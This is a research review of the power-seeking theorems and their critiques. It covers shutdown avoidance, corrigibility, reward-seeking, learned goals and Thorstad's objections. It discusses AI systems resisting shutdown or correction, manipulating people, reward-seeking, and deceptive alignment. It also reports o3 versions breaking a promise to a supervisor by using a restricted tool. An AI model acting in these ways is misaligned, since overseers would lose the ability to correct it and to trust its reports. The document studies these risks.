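Turner lists several ways to avoid the theorems' conclusions. The most practical is to use a procedure with a built-in bias towards the smaller set, such as imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrations. Imitation learning has no utility function to permute, and if the demonstrators don't seize power, there is little reason to expect the trained system to. But such a system may be unable to do much that its demonstrators can't.

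Designers could also learn enough about the objectives they will specify to rule out the power-seeking variants in advance. Turner considers this risky, because not knowing the consequences of an objective is a large part of the alignment problem. Designers could instead avoid building agents and study what a trained network has learned, an approach known as microscope AI. The real world probably lacks the required symmetries in their exact form, but Turner doubts that this matters much, since adding a little irregular randomness to an environment would hardly stop agents from trying to survive.

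Turner isn't sure that people should want to escape the tendency entirely, since they may want capable agents that gain power on their behalf. Turner and Tadepalli similarly say that if a robot mapmaker's goals match ours, we want it to avoid being switched off.

### Objectives that people could actually specify

The proofs count every permuted variant of an objective, but nobody could write down most of these variants. Pac-Man gains points for eating dots, and a football player gains them for scoring. A random permutation of either objective would give trillions of states values that follow no simple rule. In January 2022, Turner considered rewards that depend only on a few observed features, and permuted the weights on those features instead of the values of states.

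The tendency can then strengthen, weaken or disappear. In one small grid the agent can settle in two states on the left or three on the right, and counting whole copies guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours going right. If the reward depends only on the shape drawn on a state, with a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right, the guarantee rises to 2/3. But if the only features are "alive" and "dead", it falls to 1/2, however many states the living agent could reach. In another grid the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, which are negative or zero on the left and positive or zero on the right. An agent with two negative weights goes left, and still does if the weights are swapped, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

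Turner also considers the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where a player is rewarded for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a competent learner gathers that resource and has to survive to do so. If all the weights are negative, it throws its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. A commenter objected that a player with a large stock to get rid of might first try to cripple its opponent. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games, but not in the standard one, where players start with few resources.

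A theorem with a stronger assumption still holds. It requires that whenever a plausible objective favours the smaller set, the swapped versions of that objective are also plausible. Turner expects this to be true in the cases that matter, because people have quite expressive ways of specifying objectives. That expectation is a judgement about how people write reward functions and doesn't follow from the theorem.

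### When "most" runs in a circle

A commenter on the 2022 paper found a problem with the relation "most settings prefer". Take three options and three settings that are permutations of one another, and let a decision procedure give these scores:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option 1 beats option 2 in two of the three settings, option 2 beats option 3 in two, and option 3 beats option 1 in two. Elections can produce the same pattern when majorities prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A.

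The commenter proposed comparing total scores over the orbit instead of counting settings. Here each option totals 6, so they tie and the circle disappears. This fix requires a stronger form of retargetability, in which if a setting favours A by some margin, the swapped setting must favour B by at least as much. Turner called this "a nice contribution" and agreed with the parts he could check in ten minutes.

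Despite this problem, every comparison between two sets still holds, including those between surviving and dying, but one can't chain them into a ranking of three or more options. The commenter later noted that the comparisons can't form a circle when the scores are only yes or no, as when scoring whether an option is optimal.

### Coherent preferences and accepting correction

The two remaining posts apply the orbit results to other questions. One is about agents whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. Such preferences correspond to a utility function, and relabelling the outcomes in the preferences relabels them in the utility function too, so the same share of each orbit favours power in both cases. Where the theorems apply, an agent's coherence is therefore some evidence that it will try to stay alive. But if its preferences range over complete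 histories that include its own actions, its coherence is no evidence about what it will do.

The other post, formerly titled *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, is about how many reward functions lead an agent to accept correction. The agent acts for ten steps and gets reward only for its final state, which is one of three places. Unless it disables correction at the start, humans give it a new policy that takes it to a place they choose. If the reward can depend on whether the agent was corrected, there are four possible endings, and only one of them follows from accepting correction, so accepting is strictly best for at most 1/4 of any orbit.

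Turner then looks for a reward function that makes accepting correction strictly best wherever the humans want to send the agent. If the reward depends only on the final place, no such function exists, because the agent can disable correction and still go to the same place for the same reward. If the reward is higher for corrected agents, such functions exist, but they give the agent a reason to manipulate people into correcting it when they would otherwise leave it alone. Turner proved this only for one small environment, so he chose the cautious "Can Be" in the earlier title. A follow-up, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), proposes a measure of how far an AI's behaviour leaves a human able to change its policy, but does not claim to solve corrigibility.

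## The case that the theorems say little about trained AI systems

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the central objection to Turner's approach in an early exchange of comments. Turner had written that most reward functions lead to agents that seek power. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent comes about. He argued that a planner that was already highly intelligent would probably come to seek power if trained on a random reward function, but a network that starts with random weights would more likely get stuck early on with some crude habit and no real goal.

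Turner answered that people train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so it is worth knowing what optimal policies do. But those proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state, and Turner admitted in a footnote that nobody uses those algorithms for serious work. Ngo thought optimal policies were a different phenomenon from learned skill. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, and finding one for anything like the real world would take infinite computing power. You can know almost nothing about optimal play in *StarCraft* and still be sure that AlphaStar, a program that plays the game well, won't take over the world.

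In reply, Turner compared the theorems to a physicist's spherical cow. He argued that starting with a simple model and then asking which real-world differences matter is better than refusing to use one. Ngo answered that this model's simplifications were misleading, comparing it to a cow with infinite mass that seems to roll downhill but is really swallowing the hill.

Turner also offered a more modest defence, using an analogy with chess. We can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a game, but we can be confident that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that staying switched on serves most goals better, an agent more intelligent than us can see it too. This argument doesn't require the agent to be perfectly optimal, but it assumes that the agent has a goal and that this goal resembles a typical reward function. Ngo doubted both assumptions. Training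 might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes. Agents could then do well on almost any reward function without seeking power.

Turner accepted that learned goals were important but continued to defend the theory. Years later, Turner added a note to the thread saying that not listening to Ngo was "a serious error and made my work way less impactful". Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions an agent uses in its planning, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

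### What reward does in training

Turner explained the change of mind in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot might later work out that the button causes these changes. Pressing the button itself would make it more inclined to press it again, but training has so far strengthened only computations about rubbish, so the robot has no particular reason to want that. Turner concludes that reward can become what an agent wants, but does not by default. Turner also argues that a reward function isn't a kind of utility function.

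Turner disputes the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care mainly about their genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with it. If the only red object in training is the one the agent gets reward for reaching, training favours agents that pursue red objects as much as it favours agents that pursue reward.

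If Turner is right, the theorems about optimal policies don't directly apply to trained systems. Most reward functions may favour survival, but a network trained on one of them could have a different goal, or none. The essay does not show that trained agents won't seek power, though, and one of its arguments relies on instrumental convergence. A robot that cares about tidying up would avoid changing itself to care about reward instead, because then the rubbish wouldn't get picked up. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent the same reason to preserve them. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that such a robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values.

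In 2023, Turner added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods increase the probability of actions that lead to more reward, without learning a model of the environment. Turner expects similar conclusions for many other methods, but not for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition.

In the essay, Turner saw no more reason for an agent early in training to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and in 2025 Turner made the more important concession that training may well reinforce thoughts about reward in such models. Turner now says that experiments have to settle the question.

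### What Turner withdrew and what Turner still defends

Turner wrote notes on the posts after the essay. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner calls the post beautiful and its narrow technical claims correct, but says it gives "a cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions" and expects it to harm the intuitions of readers who haven't absorbed the essay.

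In 2024, Turner withdrew endorsement of the sixth post, on symmetries in the environment. Turner stands by its technical explanations but thinks its speculation was wrong. For example, the post treated as "prevalent" deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training to hide other aims, though nobody knows that it is prevalent. In a warning now at the top of the post on Turner's website, Turner calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, and writes that reward often acts more like a setting for how much the network should learn from each example.

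Turner still defends his 2022 paper with Tadepalli as informative about decision-makers that "care about things", meaning that they choose according to how many diamonds or paperclips, for example, will result. He thinks the paper makes the mistake about reward to a lesser degree and has some chance of applying to real training. Its criterion for training compares the policies that different reward functions produce, so no policy needs to have reward as its goal. Even so, Turner hesitated to publicise the paper because he feared it would encourage misguided worries about utility maximisation.

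### Do trained models come to seek reward?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can therefore get high reward without being reward-seeking. Meinke, who co-wrote the study, gives an example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026): a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles for points, exploiting its reward function without having any concept of reward.

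When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues therefore created a conflict between the two. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and developers who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is then

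(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the developers prefer them)

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The documents must cover both parties, because a model trained only on the grader's preferences might generalise them to everyone else. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a capable model may recognise them as a test.

They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average over 14 coding evaluations. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

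The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports results from an honesty test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

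| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Training one model to cheat on coding tasks increased its grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points, though the gap changed far less in a second model trained to cheat.

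These results are evidence against Turner's original expectation that thoughts about reward would play only a small part in what trained agents do, and they fit the 2025 concession much better. They don't show that the models pursue reward as a final goal, because the definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal from modification, which would be a case of instrumental convergence. They also don't bear on Turner's claim that reward functions aren't utility functions.

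The effect may also be specific to certain models or training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Variety in training might explain such differences. A habit of putting rubbish in bins earns reward in one kind of task, while working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-focused reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work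 across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Turner's essay already allowed for this exception, noting that a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-focused thinking more than any skill specific to one task. But if the prediction is correct, the exception covers the varied training that developers now give their leading language models.

Even clear proof of reward-seeking would not make the theorems about optimal policies apply again. A reward-seeker's goal is to please its grader, so we learn little about it by counting how many other reward functions favour survival. Højmark and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do without a grader. They also suggest that an extreme one might try to take over the process that produces its reward, but they infer this from its particular goal, not from a count of reward functions.

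### A theorem about learned goals

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that an agent may learn a goal other than its training reward, and ask what one can prove about such goals. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the end instead of the coin.

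In the theorem, the agent enters a new situation from which it can reach only states it never saw in training, and one of its options is to shut down. The rewards of unseen states don't affect what was optimal in training, so swapping them always produces another goal in the set.

Let r(off) be the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent receives once. Let s be a state that the agent can return to repeatedly, and let V be its expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted. With a discount rate of 0.9, for example, V is 10 for a state that the agent can enter immediately and never leave. Rewards can't be negative. If shutting down is optimal, then

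r(off) ≥ V × r(s)

When V is greater than 1, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than s. Swapping the two rewards then gives s the higher reward, and since the agent can visit s repeatedly, shutting down is no longer optimal. With n states like s, there are n such swaps. Using the same counting as in Turner's scaling law, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set, which is 90% when there are nine such states.

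Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, which Ngo had questioned, and that training picks this goal at random from the set, with every member equally likely. It also requires a patient agent and a finite number of states. The shutdown state gives its reward only once, whereas in Turner's models an agent that has shut down keeps collecting that reward forever. This assumption makes shutdown less attractive than it is in Turner's models.

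The most doubtful assumption may be that training reveals nothing about how the agent values new states. CoinRun offers some evidence against this. The agent pursued the end of the level even when the coin was in an unfamiliar place, so its goal seems to have depended on a feature that familiar and new states shared. Swapping the values of arbitrary new states could turn such a goal into one that no network would learn. Turner met the same difficulty with objectives that people could specify in practice.

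The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this way of counting in general. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most arrangements of the values favour a crime, but this hardly makes the person more likely to have become a criminal. The number of arrangements matters only if the process that formed the person's values could easily have produced them.

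Thorstad criticizes the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, which doesn't model training. Krakovna and Kramar do model it, and in their setting the training data can't rule out the swapped goals. But their theorem simply assumes that those goals are as likely as the original. Thorstad expects systems trained on a vast range of human writing to carry their values over to new situations much better than simple game-playing agents do. If so, choosing a goal at random is a poor model of their training.

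### From avoiding shutdown to endangering people

Thorstad argues that even if trained agents do tend to keep their options open, this would not make them a threat to humanity. The paper reworks *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and presents three main challenges to the theorems instead of five.

Thorstad separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught. Showing that catastrophe is likely would require establishing "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", Thorstad's term for the claim that many agents would probably pursue power, or something like it, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

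Turner and colleagues proved results about options and shutdown, but they only conjectured that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad sees little support for that conjecture. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals could include saving whales or helping people. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

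Thorstad next imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, we give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

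Turner's work on realistic objectives suggests an answer, which is to count only the outcomes that the agent's goal can distinguish. A goal that ignores sheep treats Dreamland as a single outcome. But then predicting how strongly an agent will avoid shutdown requires knowing something about its goal. Dreamland would also be a poor safety measure, because an agent that counts sheep forever is useless and its developers would keep retraining it until it preferred to work.

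The best reply to Thorstad's main argument starts from the generality of the shutdown theorem, which covers patient, optimal agents with almost any goal. Thorstad takes it to mean that agents already bent on disempowering humanity would resist being switched off. But an agent that wants to stay on has some reason to weaken whoever can switch it off, even if it has nothing against people. This is close to Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture. The argument doesn't establish how far the agent would go, since hiding a copy of itself might be enough to avoid shutdown. Tarsney's result about absolute power helps here, because it implies that most agents with randomly chosen goals and a good chance of complete control would be tempted to take it. But that result also averages over possible goals, so Thorstad could object that training doesn't choose goals that way.

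The bank example also assumes an agent that already cares about other people. The main question in alignment is whether AI systems will care enough, and the theorems can't settle it. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because language models understand morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

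However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act. In the honesty test by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 had learned from the documents that the company's leaders wanted honesty, and it still broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task. But that version had no safety training, and breaking a promise in a coding exercise is far less serious than anything Thorstad means by catastrophe.
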